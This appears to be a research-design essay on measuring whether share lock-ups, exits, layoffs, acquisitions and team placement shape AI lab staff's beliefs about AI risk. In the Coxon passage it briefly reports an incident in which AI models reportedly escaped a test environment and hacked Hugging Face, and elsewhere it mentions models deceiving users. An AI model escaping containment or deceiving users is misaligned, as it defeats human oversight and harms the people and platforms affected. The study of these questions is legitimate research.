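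Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) gives a reported value of $232 billion for the shares held by the company's roughly 5,300 employees, an average of about $44 million each. Early employees probably own far more than recent recruits.

Most of these shares could not be sold immediately. Under a lock-up, existing shareholders agree not to sell for a set period after a listing. The table gives the largest number of shares that could become available for sale on each date, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

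| Release date | Shares released, at most |
|---|---|
| First day of trading | 315 million, from current and former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders |
| 15 December 2026 | 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the company reports its 2026 results | 1.7 billion |

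More shares are released after each later earnings report until all have been released. The four dates from December to February cover both Class A and Class N shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of Class N as mainly strategic business partners, so a researcher can't assume that all the shares released on those dates belong to staff. Each employee's own agreement would show whether their shares are among them.

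The first-day release applied to staff, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports that the group could sell no more than 10% of its locked-up securities. If the limit applied equally to everyone, a person who sold as much as possible still had 90% of their original exposure to the share price.

That makes the first day a poor test of whether exposure to the share price affects beliefs. Suppose selling all their shares would change a person's risk estimate by 5 points, and selling a tenth would change it by half a point. Under the same assumptions as the applicant panel, detecting the half-point change would take about 15,000 people per group, and each group would be nearly three times the size of Anthropic's whole staff. The first day is a better test of whether needing the job affects what staff are willing to say. A tenth of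 the average holding is worth about $4.4 million, enough that many people would never need a salary again. If long-serving staff became more willing to call AI dangerous after selling a tenth of their shares, the likelier cause would be that they no longer feared losing their jobs.

### Which employees to compare

Researchers can compare employees who had vested shares when a release allowed sales with employees who had no vested shares yet. A release date that applies to everyone's shares does not create a comparison group by itself. The first day of trading did separate the seven founders from the rest of the staff, but that division is less useful because seven people are too few to study and are not very similar to the others.

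Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, so at least some staff there have to wait for their shares. If the wait is one year, people who joined in October 2025 would have had shares by the first day of trading, while people who joined in December 2025 would not. For the release on 2 February 2027, if it covers staff, the comparison would be between people who joined in January 2026 and people who joined in March. If Anthropic was hiring 40 people a week at the time, eight weeks on either side of the cutoff would give 320 people per group. Slightly under half of each group would have to answer every survey to reach the 150 that the applicant panel needed. The second survey would have to take place within a few weeks of the release, before the later group's shares start to vest.

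Before the listing, some Anthropic employees had sold part of their shares privately to investors, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*, so they had less to gain from the first day of trading. Comparing them with colleagues who had not sold is informative only if a rule, rather than the employees' own choice, determined who could sell.

Among people hired a few weeks apart, only some may have shares to sell when the lock-up ends. If incentives affect beliefs, a gap should then open between the two groups' beliefs. Those who can sell would move away from beliefs that favoured the share price or their job, and the others would follow once they could sell their own shares. If people who sold persuaded their colleagues, the gap would understate the effect of selling. Selection, conformity and private evidence would not produce a gap. Selective exit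 could produce one among current staff if newly rich employees resign, but that gap should disappear when the researcher includes the people who left.

Researchers should compare people who could sell their shares with people who could not, regardless of who did sell. Someone who has just seen an alarming test result may sell because of it, and comparing sellers with non-sellers would then make it look as if selling had caused the alarm.

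In an invented example, estimates rise by 3 points more among people who can sell their shares than among people who can't, and 60% of those who can sell do so. If being allowed to sell changes beliefs only through selling, the effect on those who sold is 3 / 0.6, or 5 points. That assumption could fail, because being allowed to sell may also affect people who keep their shares. For example, an employee who could have sold at $111.50 when trading opened, but still held the shares when they closed at $88.30 the next day, may have been preoccupied with the missed sale all week.

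Share sales are also a poor measure of worry about AI. Anyone with most of their wealth in one company has good reason to sell, whatever they think of the technology. The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* describes how shares in the AI chipmaker Cerebras fell sharply in the six months after its listing, which hurt employees who kept theirs. Worry about extinction gives people little financial reason to sell, because extinction would make the proceeds as worthless as the shares.

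The baseline survey is the weak point of any study that starts now, because employees knew in advance that a listing was coming. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported before the listing that the company was considering unusually long lock-ups, and the amended filing of 10 November set out the dates. Employees who expect to be rich in February may begin to change their beliefs in November, much as applicants may change their minds before an interview.

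Anthropic polled its staff in August 2026, before its public filing. If the company could match the answers to start dates and shareholdings without identifying anyone, repeating the poll in the spring would show whether expectations of AI progress changed more among people who had become able to sell their shares. The poll did not cover risk beliefs. Researchers could still survey staff about those before the later share releases, although some of the change may already have happened by then.

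### Evidence on whether stakes change beliefs

People with money at stake may know the truth and keep quiet about it. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) tested this idea on mid-level managers who traded and issued mortgage-backed securities before the financial crisis. Their bonuses depended on a booming mortgage market, so their public optimism was weak evidence of what they believed. Their decisions about their own homes were better evidence, because they stood to lose their own money if prices fell. If they had secretly expected a crash, they should have sold houses, or at least avoided buying more, between 2004 and 2006.

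The researchers took names from the attendance list of a large industry conference in 2006 and traced each person's home purchases and sales in public records. They compared these managers with stock analysts who did not cover housebuilders and with lawyers who did not specialise in property. The analysts worked for similar firms and probably received similar bonuses, so comparing the managers with them helped to rule out greater wealth as the only reason the managers bought houses.

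The managers had not foreseen the crash. Average house prices in 20 large US cities doubled between 2000 and 2006 and then fell by more than 30%. The managers increased their exposure to housing during the boom, especially by buying second homes and moving to more expensive houses, and their property investments did significantly worse than those of either comparison group. The results were particularly poor for managers at firms whose shares did badly in the crisis.

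This is good evidence that the optimism was sincere, so reported and held beliefs agreed at least in this case, but it isn't evidence that money caused the optimism. People who believed in housing may have been more likely to take jobs in mortgage finance, and colleagues may have convinced one another. Cheng and colleagues also could not see whether the managers protected themselves in other ways, such as by betting against housing shares. Their study concerns the housing market in general, not the high-risk loans that did much of the damage, since these managers did not take out such loans.

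Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz, in *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015), studied employees at Google, Ford and an unnamed industrial conglomerate who could bet on questions about the business, and so had an incentive to be accurate. The average squared error of the resulting forecasts was as much as 25% lower than that of the companies' own experts. At Google, though, prices were biased towards outcomes that were good for the company. The bias shrank over time, and more experienced traders tended to bet against it.

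Employees can therefore be well informed and still lean towards good news about their employer. As with the mortgage managers, the cause is uncertain. Owning Google shares might have made people optimistic, or optimists might have joined Google. The traders could also learn from their mistakes because they bet on events that would soon be settled, but a lab employee who underestimates the risk of extinction gets no such correction.

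To separate the effect of holding a stake from the kind of person who acquires one, researchers have to assign stakes at random. *Valuing Peace* (Jha and Shayo, 2019) reports an experiment that did so with 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters before the March 2015 election. Of these, 1,036 were assigned to receive either shares or vouchers for buying them, worth about $50 or $100, and the other 309 were the control group. The shares and vouchers were tied to Israeli or Palestinian companies and indices, except for a few vouchers tied to other countries in the region. Each week for up to seven weeks, participants could trade a tenth of their holdings, and they lost that tenth if they made no decision.

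Peace talks tend to raise share prices in both places, so shareholders had a reason to favour them. Among people assigned shares or vouchers, 30.9% voted for parties that supported restarting the peace process, compared with 24.8% of the control group. For parties sceptical of peace talks, the figures were 31.2% and 35.8%. This second difference is less certain, since chance alone could fairly easily produce one as large.

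About a fifth of the people assigned to trade never took part. Jha and Shayo kept them in the comparison, for the same reason that a study of Anthropic should keep staff who could sell but didn't. After adjusting for people's characteristics, assignment raised the vote for pro-peace parties by 5.9 percentage points. Dividing that by the 81% who took part gives an effect of about 7.3 points on those who traded.

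The participants did not seem to be trying to please the researchers. Jha and Shayo asked about politics in separate surveys, and when they asked participants what might be learned from the study, only one mentioned the elections.

The researchers made a third of the shareholders sell everything the weekend before the vote, so these people no longer had anything to gain from the outcome. Their votes still shifted at least as much as those of people who kept their shares, which is the most relevant finding for lab employees. A $50 stake also had almost as much effect as a $100 one. Shareholders started to follow financial news and came to expect larger economic benefits from peace, and the effect on voting intentions was still there a year later. Owning shares seems to have influenced votes more by changing what people paid attention to and learned than by giving them a financial interest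 in the outcome.

If shares in a lab work the same way, selling them will not restore an employee's earlier beliefs. A study of Anthropic's lock-up dates could then find no change even though years of owning shares had shifted people's views. Such a result would count against a continuing financial motive but not against an effect of having owned shares. A better test would compare people whose grants differed in size because of a price change, since this captures the effect of a larger stake over the whole period, including any effect on attention.

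The experiment is a weaker guide to the direction of the effect. Its participants held broad indices and shares in banks and telecoms companies, all of which lose value in a war. Jha and Shayo expected that large stakes in companies that profit from conflict would increase support for peace less. Shares in a frontier lab resemble both kinds of investment, because the lab profits from rapid AI development but would lose everything in a catastrophe. The amounts are also hardly comparable, as the average Anthropic employee's reported holding is several hundred thousand times larger than $100.

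Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, researchers could run a similar experiment on AI risk without any lab's cooperation. They could recruit software engineers who work elsewhere and randomly give a third of them $100 of Anthropic shares, a third $100 in a fund that tracks the whole stock market, and the rest nothing. A seemingly unrelated survey would ask about AI risk before the gifts and again several months later. Under the assumptions used for the applicant panel, detecting a 2-point effect would take about 940 people per group, and the gifts would cost about $94,000 for each of the two groups that received them. If the engineers with Anthropic shares changed their estimates more than those with the fund, the difference could not come from selection, colleagues or private evidence, because none of them would have worked at the lab.

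## What departures, layoffs and acquisitions can reveal

If a job sustains a belief, the belief should change when the job ends. Of the four invented engineers, Ben should drift back towards 10% after he leaves and sells his shares, and Chloe should move towards the views of her next team. Ana and Dev should stay at 3%. Studying exits therefore works like the applicant panel in reverse, and can provide evidence about people who weren't surveyed before they joined.

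A belief that doesn't change after someone leaves is harder to interpret. The Israeli voters in Jha and Shayo's experiment kept their new political preferences after selling their shares, so a job's effect on beliefs could also outlast the job. Dev's case also becomes less clear with time, because he no longer sees unpublished results and what he learned about one generation of models applies less to the next. If his estimate rises a year after he leaves, it may be only because he no longer sees reassuring evidence.

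### What a leaver's warning could mean

When someone resigns and warns the public about AI, alarm may have caused the exit. Or the person may have been alarmed for years and only now feel free to say so. The alarm may also have grown after the exit, because of new colleagues, interviews and the wish to justify giving up the job. The invented figures below show how the same person would answer a confidential survey in each case.

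| | A year before leaving | A month before | A month after | A year after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm caused the exit | 10% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Alarm was always there | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Alarm grew afterwards | 10% | 10% | 15% | 30% |

Researchers can't tell from a survey taken a year after someone leaves a lab whether that person's alarm about AI risk was long-standing, was new when they left, or grew afterwards. Adding a survey from a month before the exit would identify alarm that grew afterwards, but researchers also need an earlier survey to tell whether the alarm was new when the person left. Without surveys, the best substitute is something the person wrote or said at the time.

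Jacob Coxon published his warning on 8 September 2026, the day he resigned from Anthropic, so the alarm it expressed cannot have developed after he left. How long he had been alarmed is less clear. He told Booth (2026), in *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, that no single breakthrough had made him leave. He had concluded that AI progress was speeding up and was not under control. He pointed to recent AI results in mathematics and to an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Those events were only weeks or months old, which suggests that his alarm rose shortly before he left.

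But Coxon also said that it takes time to "fully internalize emotionally" the chance that everything goes wrong. He seems to have accepted the probability first and responded to it emotionally only later. If so, his estimate may have barely changed before he resigned, and a survey that asked only for a probability would have missed the change that mattered.

Coxon had also moved from OpenAI to Anthropic that year. According to Mills, he spent most of his three years in the industry at OpenAI and only four months at Anthropic. He told Booth that Anthropic's staff debated the dangers openly, while OpenAI was more guarded, partly because people there leaked more. His move and his resignation four months later are what we'd expect if he came to share his new colleagues' worries, if he was already worried and chose Anthropic for that reason, or if that summer's incidents would have alarmed him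 anywhere. His private messages from 2025 would help to settle which explanation is right, but a new interview probably wouldn't.

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI became public on 3 October, when The Atlantic published his essay about it. He had spent three and a half years at the company and written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

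Robinson's complaint is mainly about how the company behaves. A person can decide their employer is careless without changing their view of how dangerous the technology is. If a survey had asked about each step of the risk separately, only his answer about safeguards might have changed.

He also argued that trial and error guarantees periodic failures and that these failures are growing as systems get more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). This suggests that he formed the view gradually, by watching launches. His 12 launch reports are an unusually long written record from before an exit, but they are poor evidence of what he believed because they are company documents. His comments on the drafts would be better evidence.

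The case of Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, is more useful as evidence. In March 2023, while still at Google, he told CBS News that he had until recently expected general-purpose AI to be 20 to 50 years away and now thought it might take 20 years or less. Asked whether AI could wipe out humanity, he said it was "not inconceivable" and that this was all he would say. He left about five weeks later, explaining that he wanted to discuss the dangers without considering the effect on Google. His case shows that a departure can follow a real change of mind during employment and also let the person say what they had been holding back.

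Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, had worked on AI risk at research nonprofits before he joined the company, so his concern about the subject cannot have begun with his departure.

Statements by people who stay also help show whether leaving frees people to speak. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks publicly confirmed parts of Coxon's warning while still working at Anthropic. At least senior staff there, then, can express alarm without resigning. According to VandeHei and Allen, Coxon maintains that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press and express fear in private. These accounts can both be true if people share their worry publicly but understate how strong it is.

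### Why leavers are a poor sample

After a series of safety researchers left OpenAI in 2024, an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued that their departures should count as a warning sign. If the researchers sincerely thought the risks from AI were grave, it reasoned, they would give up perhaps their best chance to work on the problem only if the company had abandoned its commitment to safety work. The article also considered that the researchers might not have been sincere, or that OpenAI might no longer have needed them because it had solved the safety problem or realised that its systems would never be powerful enough to be dangerous.

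The argument is reasonable as evidence of what the leavers thought of OpenAI, but weaker as evidence of how dangerous AI is, since equally worried people stayed. Coxon discussed his decision with many colleagues and found broad agreement that the industry's course was risky. He said a kind of fatalism kept them in their jobs: they expected the race to continue whatever they did and tried to make their own part of it as safe as possible. If he is right, leavers may differ from stayers in how much they think one person can change, and a survey of risk beliefs might find little difference between them.

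Public resignations are also a small and unusual subset of exits. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four senior people who publicly left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week of February. People who leave reassured about the risk, bored with the work or wealthy have little reason to write an essay about it. In a hypothetical example, 100 people leave a lab in a year, and five of them publish warnings that put the risk at 40%. If the other 95 give an average estimate of 10%, the average for all 100 is 11.5%, but someone who read only the published warnings would guess 40%. A researcher can avoid this bias by listing everyone who left, for instance from public career profiles, and surveying all of them.

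Even a complete list of departures would be hard to interpret if worried people had a special reason to leave that year. Bengio's appeal of 8 October 2026 gave employees who prioritise safety such a reason, so the more of them it persuades to leave, the more selective exit it creates. Suppose that 300 of a lab's 1,000 employees put the risk at 30% and the other 700 put it at 5% (invented figures). If a fifth of the worried group leaves in response, the leavers average 30% and the average among the remaining 940 falls from 12.5% to about 11.4%, though nobody has changed their mind.

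The effect on a single team can be much larger. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, and that only about 16 were left by August 2024. He suspected that those who had left shared his view that OpenAI was close to building AGI and was not ready for it. A later survey of the remaining safety staff would have measured the beliefs of people willing to stay while many of their colleagues left.

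Where leavers go also matters. Bengio runs LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build AI that is safe by design. An engineer who moved there from a frontier lab would exchange the lab's incentives for new ones and join colleagues who have built their careers around AI risk. If the engineer became more worried, the old job might have suppressed the worry or the new one might have caused it. Following people who moved to universities, ordinary software companies and LawZero would show whether the change depends on the destination.

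### Exits that employees did not choose

Layoffs are better evidence than resignations because the employer decides who goes and when. If a company closes an office to save money, the employees there did not leave because of their beliefs about risk, and losing the job is more likely to have caused any later change in those beliefs.

Labour economists have long used this approach to study wages. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) compared long-serving Pennsylvania workers who left distressed firms with similar workers who kept their jobs. The displaced workers lost about a quarter of their earnings in the long term, and the losses began before they left. Beliefs could also shift early. Staff who hear rumours of cuts may stop defending the company months before the announcement, so a survey in the week before a layoff would be too late for a baseline.

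It also matters whether managers choose individuals or close a whole unit. In *Layoffs and Lemons*, Gibbons and Katz (1991) found that white-collar workers who lost their jobs in layoffs later earned less than those whose plant had closed. They argued that employers use discretion in layoffs to get rid of weaker workers, and that other employers know this. At a lab, employees' beliefs could also affect whom managers choose. A manager who must cut three people from a team of ten may keep those who cause the fewest arguments about safety.

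Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division in October 2025, Axios reported, but spared TBD Lab, a new group that included many of its most expensive recruits. A researcher could compare teams that Meta cut heavily with similar teams that it cut lightly. Including everyone who was on those teams before the layoffs, whether or not they kept their jobs, would prevent managers' choices of whom to cut from affecting the result. Comparing the people who lost their jobs with those in TBD Lab would be misleading, because the two groups had joined at different times, for different work and on very different pay.

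A dismissal for misconduct is the least useful kind of involuntary exit because it could easily be linked to the employee's beliefs about risk. Bot Mutiny cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI parted ways with three safety researchers over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information. The researchers may not have chosen to leave, but more alarmed employees might also be more willing to share information with outsiders.

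When a lab closes a whole safety team, managers don't choose which individuals to cut, but the team is still far from a random sample of the lab. Its members chose to work on safety, and most were probably already more worried than their colleagues. The company also chose which team to close. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people, and its AGI Readiness team in 2024 as their leaders left, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. If a leader quits over a dispute with the company, the most alarmed members may leave too, and those still there when the team closes would then be less alarmed than the original team.

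Closures also cause further resignations. Futurism reported that Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher, left OpenAI after Miles Brundage, a close colleague who had led the AGI Readiness team, departed and the team was closed. She chose to leave, but these events prompted her decision, so neither "ordinary voluntary leaver" nor "laid off" describes her accurately. The simplest rule is to classify people by the team they were on before the closure, regardless of what they did next.

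The best test for conformity may come from people who lose their team but keep their job. They have the same employer, salary and shares but work among different colleagues. If safety researchers who moved to product teams became less worried about AI risk than researchers whose team survived, money would be an unlikely explanation. In 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under one leader, and its head of safety systems left, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Such a reorganisation could provide a test if it changed whom people work with every day as well as whom they report to. New projects would also expose them to different evidence, so the test would not fully isolate conformity. The sample would also be small, since a team of 30 is a fifth of the 150 people that the applicant panel needed in each group.

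### When a new owner takes over

In an acquisition, people who chose one employer end up working for another. SpaceX absorbed the frontier lab xAI in February 2026 and, according to DevOps.com, has also bought the coding tool Cursor. Cursor's staff had joined a start-up whose product ran on models from several competing labs, and they now work for the owner of one of those labs. Some of them might never have applied to xAI, which makes them useful to study, because selection into xAI cannot explain any later change in their beliefs.

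A study would compare them with engineers at similar coding start-ups that nobody bought, using difference-in-differences, as in the applicant panel. The researcher surveys both groups before anyone expects a deal, surveys them again a year after it closes, and keeps everyone who quits in the sample. Suppose the Cursor staff go from 14% to 10% and the comparison group goes from 15% to 14% (invented figures):

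Effect of the acquisition = (10 − 14) − (14 − 15) = −3 points

Cursor's maker had more than 300 staff in November 2025, so the 150 people that the applicant panel needed would be within reach. But this calculation assumes that each person's change is independent of everyone else's. People in one company share whatever happens to it, so the study has a sample of one acquired company, however many people answer. For example, if a popular manager at Cursor had spent the year telling everyone to relax, the whole group would have become calmer even if the acquisition by SpaceX had no effect.

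A partial remedy is to calculate the average change in belief at each comparison start-up as well. With 19 comparison start-ups, Cursor would have a 1 in 20 chance of showing the largest fall if the acquisition had no effect on beliefs and every company was equally likely to show it. Evidence from several acquisitions in different years would be more convincing.

When one company hires only some of another's staff, it splits a single workforce between employers. In July 2025, after OpenAI's planned purchase of the coding start-up Windsurf fell through, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and some of its research staff in a $2.4 billion deal, CNBC reported. Three days later Cognition, a start-up that makes an AI coding agent, announced it was buying the rest of the company. People who had been colleagues the previous week now worked either for the owner of a frontier lab or for a smaller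 firm that was not a frontier lab. Meta also hired leaders and some staff from the data-labelling company Scale AI in June 2025, and Nvidia did the same with the chipmaker Groq that December. Both Scale AI and Groq kept operating.

Former colleagues are a closer comparison group than strangers at another start-up. But Google chose particular researchers, who were probably more senior and better informed than the people it left behind. Those left behind may also have felt abandoned in the first few days, and within weeks Cognition had laid off 30 of them and offered the others buyouts, according to The Information. A change in either group's beliefs could open a gap between them.

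Acquisitions also change several things on the same day, and the mixture differs from deal to deal.

| Event | Money | Colleagues | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI becomes part of SpaceX | Shares in a lab become shares in a broader company | Mostly the same at first | Mostly the same |
| SpaceX buys Cursor | A stake in a start-up gives way to the buyer's pay and shares | The same team, plus xAI's staff | Possible access to a frontier lab's unreleased work |
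| Google hires part of Windsurf | A large payout for some, then Google's pay | Mostly new | Possible access to a frontier lab's unreleased work |
| Cognition buys the rest of Windsurf | A new employer's pay and shares | Some old colleagues gone, new ones added | Still outside a frontier lab |

If Cursor's engineers became less worried, the cause could be their SpaceX shares, their new colleagues, xAI's test results or some combination of these. The −3 points would measure the combined effect, and the two averages alone couldn't separate it into parts. Comparing employees within the company could help. Some may move into xAI's offices while others stay put, and some may get access to unreleased models because their project requires it. If those with access changed their beliefs and equally paid colleagues without it did not, information would be a better explanation than money.

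xAI's merger with SpaceX comes closest to changing only employees' financial stake in the lab. Reuters reported that the deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, so xAI made up a fifth of the combined company. An employee who swapped $1 million of xAI shares for SpaceX shares then had only about $200,000 invested in the lab, while doing much the same work with much the same people. If a stake in the lab had been reducing employees' worry about AI risk, that effect should have weakened after the merger. But senior people left xAI that same month, as Tech Brew reported, so a researcher would need to follow them too. The employees also kept a large stake in a company with the same chief executive and big plans for AI, so their incentive shrank by less than the 80% drop in their xAI holdings.

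### What happened when Sinclair bought television stations

The closest precedent for such a study is from local television. American stations owned by Sinclair Broadcast Group, a large company known for its conservative commentary, covered politics differently from other stations. That could have been because Sinclair changed their coverage, or because it owned stations where viewers wanted that coverage. *Local News and National Politics* (Martin and McCrain, 2019) used an acquisition to tell these explanations apart.

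In September 2017 Sinclair bought Bonten Media Group, which owned stations in a handful of markets. Martin and McCrain collected news transcripts from 743 stations, covering months before and after the purchase. They used a statistical model that groups words into topics to estimate how much time each station gave to national and local politics. To measure political slant, they checked how closely the language on air resembled phrases that Republicans or Democrats favoured in Congress. They compared the change at the stations Sinclair had bought with the change at other stations in the same markets. Both groups served the same viewers and had the same local events to report, so a shift in local opinion or a big local story should have affected both.

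After Sinclair bought the stations, the share of their coverage devoted to national politics rose by about 3 percentage points relative to the other stations, roughly a quarter of the average level. Most of the increase replaced coverage of local politics. Coverage also moved to the right by about one standard deviation, which is large compared with the usual differences between stations. Viewership fell slightly, if it changed at all. It should have grown if Sinclair had been responding to what viewers wanted, so the evidence suggests that the owner caused the changes.

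The study relies on a few stations from a single deal and followed them for only a few months under their new owner. The result is still fairly convincing because the study compared stations within the same markets, so a rival explanation has to involve something that happened that autumn to the Bonten stations but not to the other stations in their markets.

A study of AI staff could borrow that comparison by matching Cursor's engineers with engineers who build similar products in the same city and follow the same news. The size and speed of the effect are much less applicable to AI staff's beliefs, because an owner can change what a station broadcasts by giving an order. Sinclair sent its stations segments that they had to air, and a newsreader could read these without believing them. Martin and McCrain also measured coverage by station, so replacing a reporter with a more conservative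 one would have shifted the coverage even if neither reporter had changed their mind.

Broadcast content is therefore most like the part of reported belief that the employer controls. A researcher could repeat the analysis with AI start-ups, comparing their blog posts, safety documents and conference talks before and after acquisition, without asking anyone's permission. If the texts expressed less concern about AI risk within three months, the most likely explanation would be a new communications department. To find out whether the engineers had also become less concerned, the researcher would need to survey the same people confidentially before and after the deal.

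## Comparing safety and capabilities teams, and measuring pressure from colleagues

Researchers can also compare people who work for the same lab on different teams. A safety team works on making models safe, while a capabilities team works on making them more powerful. Both teams have the same leaders, many of their members hold similar shares in the company, and they can read many of the same internal reports. If safety staff put the risk of catastrophe at 24% on average and capabilities staff at 12% (invented figures), these shared features can't easily explain the gap.

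The disadvantage is that anything that changes both teams' beliefs equally cancels out. If owning shares had lowered every employee's estimate by 5 points, the gap would still be 12 points. The comparison therefore can't show how far the lab has influenced its staff as a whole.

### What still differs between teams

People choose their team partly because of what they believe. An engineer who expects AI to cause a catastrophe has much more reason to apply to a safety team than one who thinks the danger is exaggerated. This is selection inside the lab, and it could produce all 12 points before anyone joins the team.

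Each job also gives people an incentive to hold a particular view. A safety researcher's budget and promotions depend on other people agreeing that the danger is serious, while a capabilities engineer's depend on more powerful models being worth building. These incentives remain even when both hold equal shares in the company.

The teams also see different evidence, even with access to the same files, because the safety team's job is to look for failures. If a model deceived its user in 1 of every 10,000 ordinary conversations, a safety researcher who designs tests to provoke deception might see it in 1 test out of 5, while a capabilities engineer might never see it. The researcher would understand the failure better but might overestimate how common it is, and the engineer might underestimate how common it is. A survey could ask both teams to estimate a rate that the lab has already measured.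 If safety staff said 1 in 100 and capabilities staff said 1 in a million in this example, both teams' daily work would have misled them.

### Moving people between teams

Following people who change teams is a better design because researchers can compare each person's answers before and after the move. But people may have moved because they had already changed their minds. The invented figures below show why researchers need to survey people more than once before they move.

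| | A year before the move | A month before | A year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved from capabilities to safety | 12% | 18% | 20% |
| Stayed in capabilities | 12% | 12% | 12% |

With only the first and last surveys, a researcher would attribute the full 8-point rise to the safety team. The middle survey shows that 6 of those points came before the move and may have prompted it. The new team accounts for about 2 points, or somewhat more if future teammates had begun to persuade the people who moved before they joined.

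In a reorganisation, executives decide who works where, so employees' own choices matter less. But as with layoffs, the executives' choices could still depend on employees' beliefs, for example if executives send the least troublesome safety researchers to product teams.

Random assignment removes this problem. A lab could randomly assign half its new engineers to spend six months on a safety team and then six months on a capabilities team, and the other half to do the reverse. Suppose everyone initially estimates the risk at 14%, and after six months the engineers who started in safety average 19% while the others are still at 14% (invented figures). The safety placement would then have raised estimates by 5 points.

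The swap also helps distinguish private evidence from conformity or incentives. If the people who began in safety stay at 19% after they leave, and the others rise to 19% when they join, the effect of working in safety lasts beyond the placement, as we would expect if it came from private evidence. If the two groups' figures switch instead, beliefs follow the current team, which fits conformity or incentives better.

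With random assignment, researchers can adjust for people's first answers instead of subtracting them, which is more precise. Under the assumptions of the applicant panel, detecting a 5-point effect would take this many people in each group:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² × (1 − 0.7²) / 5² ≈ 130

The true number would be higher, because teammates share a manager and hear the same news. A hundred and thirty people in five teams provide less evidence than the same number in forty teams.

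A lab that won't assign jobs by lottery might still assign short placements that way. If 60 capabilities engineers volunteered for 20 places on a safety team, a lottery would leave 40 similar people as a comparison group. The lab would need about five such rounds to match the precision of a study with 130 people per group, and the result would apply only to engineers who volunteer.

Even a perfect lottery measures the combined effect of a team's mission, its members and the evidence they see.

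### Debaters who came to believe their own side

Debating competitions nearly isolate the effect of defending a position, because the organisers randomly assign debaters to sides. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions.

In each round, the organisers announced a motion, such as one regretting the European Union's introduction of free movement, and gave debaters 15 minutes to prepare without doing any research. Just before the speeches, the debaters estimated the probability that certain factual statements were true. The researchers had chosen statements that would help one side if true. For the motion on free movement, one statement concerned the share of British people who thought the Schengen area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. Debaters also estimated the chance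 that the side proposing the motion would win most of the other debates on the same motion. Accurate answers improved their chance of winning a cash prize.

At the start of the competitions, before anyone knew the motions, debaters who would later argue for and against them gave the same factual answers on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, the two sides were 7.2 percentage points apart, with each side more inclined to believe the statements that helped its case. They were also 5.9 points apart on which side would win in other debates. After an hour of listening to both sides, they were still about 5 points apart on the facts and about 8 points apart on who would win.

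Each gap is the distance between the two sides, so each side moved by only about half that much. The researchers checked this with judges at the online competitions, who had no side to defend and whose factual answers fell between those of the two sides.

The debaters seem to have believed their answers, since raising the prize from €5 to €50 did not detectably reduce the effect on their factual beliefs. Experienced and successful debaters shifted less on the facts, but they were just as overconfident about their side's case. The judges, who know debating well, predicted that debaters would persuade themselves, so awareness of the effect does not seem to prevent it. The evidence that debaters also became more willing to donate to a charity aligned with their side was weak.

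Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters put more effort into thinking of arguments for their own side, and the researchers suggest that people fail to allow for this when they form their beliefs. Lab staff do similar work. A safety researcher may spend a week working out how a model could escape oversight, while a capabilities engineer spends it explaining why the next model should get more computing power. Two teams whose members started with the same beliefs and saw the same test results could therefore end up several points apart on AI risk.

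The experiment is a poor guide to the size of that gap. Debaters defended a position for little more than an hour, whereas lab staff may do so for years, with their careers at stake. But the debaters' beliefs may have been unusually easy to shift, because they were answering obscure factual questions and their average answers were close to 50%. The effects were also only about 21% as large as the average effect in earlier laboratory studies.

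A safety team's mission could also bias its members' risk estimates in either direction. The team is easier to justify if AI is dangerous, but its work looks more successful if the safeguards are effective. A safety researcher might exaggerate both the danger and the effectiveness of the safeguards, and the errors could cancel out in an overall risk estimate. This is another reason to ask about alignment and safeguards separately.

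A lab could repeat the debating experiment on its own staff in an afternoon. It would randomly assign engineers to prepare the case for or against releasing a model, then ask each of them for a private forecast of the model's performance in tests scheduled for the next month. Any gap between the two groups' forecasts would come from preparing the argument, since their colleagues, shares and access to information would be the same on average.

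### Showing answers to colleagues

Conformity is harder to isolate because agreement within a team is not evidence that its members influenced one another (the reflection problem). Researchers can get closer to isolating it by varying who will see employees' answers.

Everyone at the lab answers the same question about risk. The researchers tell a random half that only a university will see their answers, and tell the other half that teammates will see their answers and names. Apart from chance differences, the two halves hold the same beliefs, so a difference between their answers shows how much the audience affects what people say. The following figures are invented.

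| Team | Private answers | Visible answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 22% | 26% | +4 points |
| Capabilities | 14% | 9% | −5 points |
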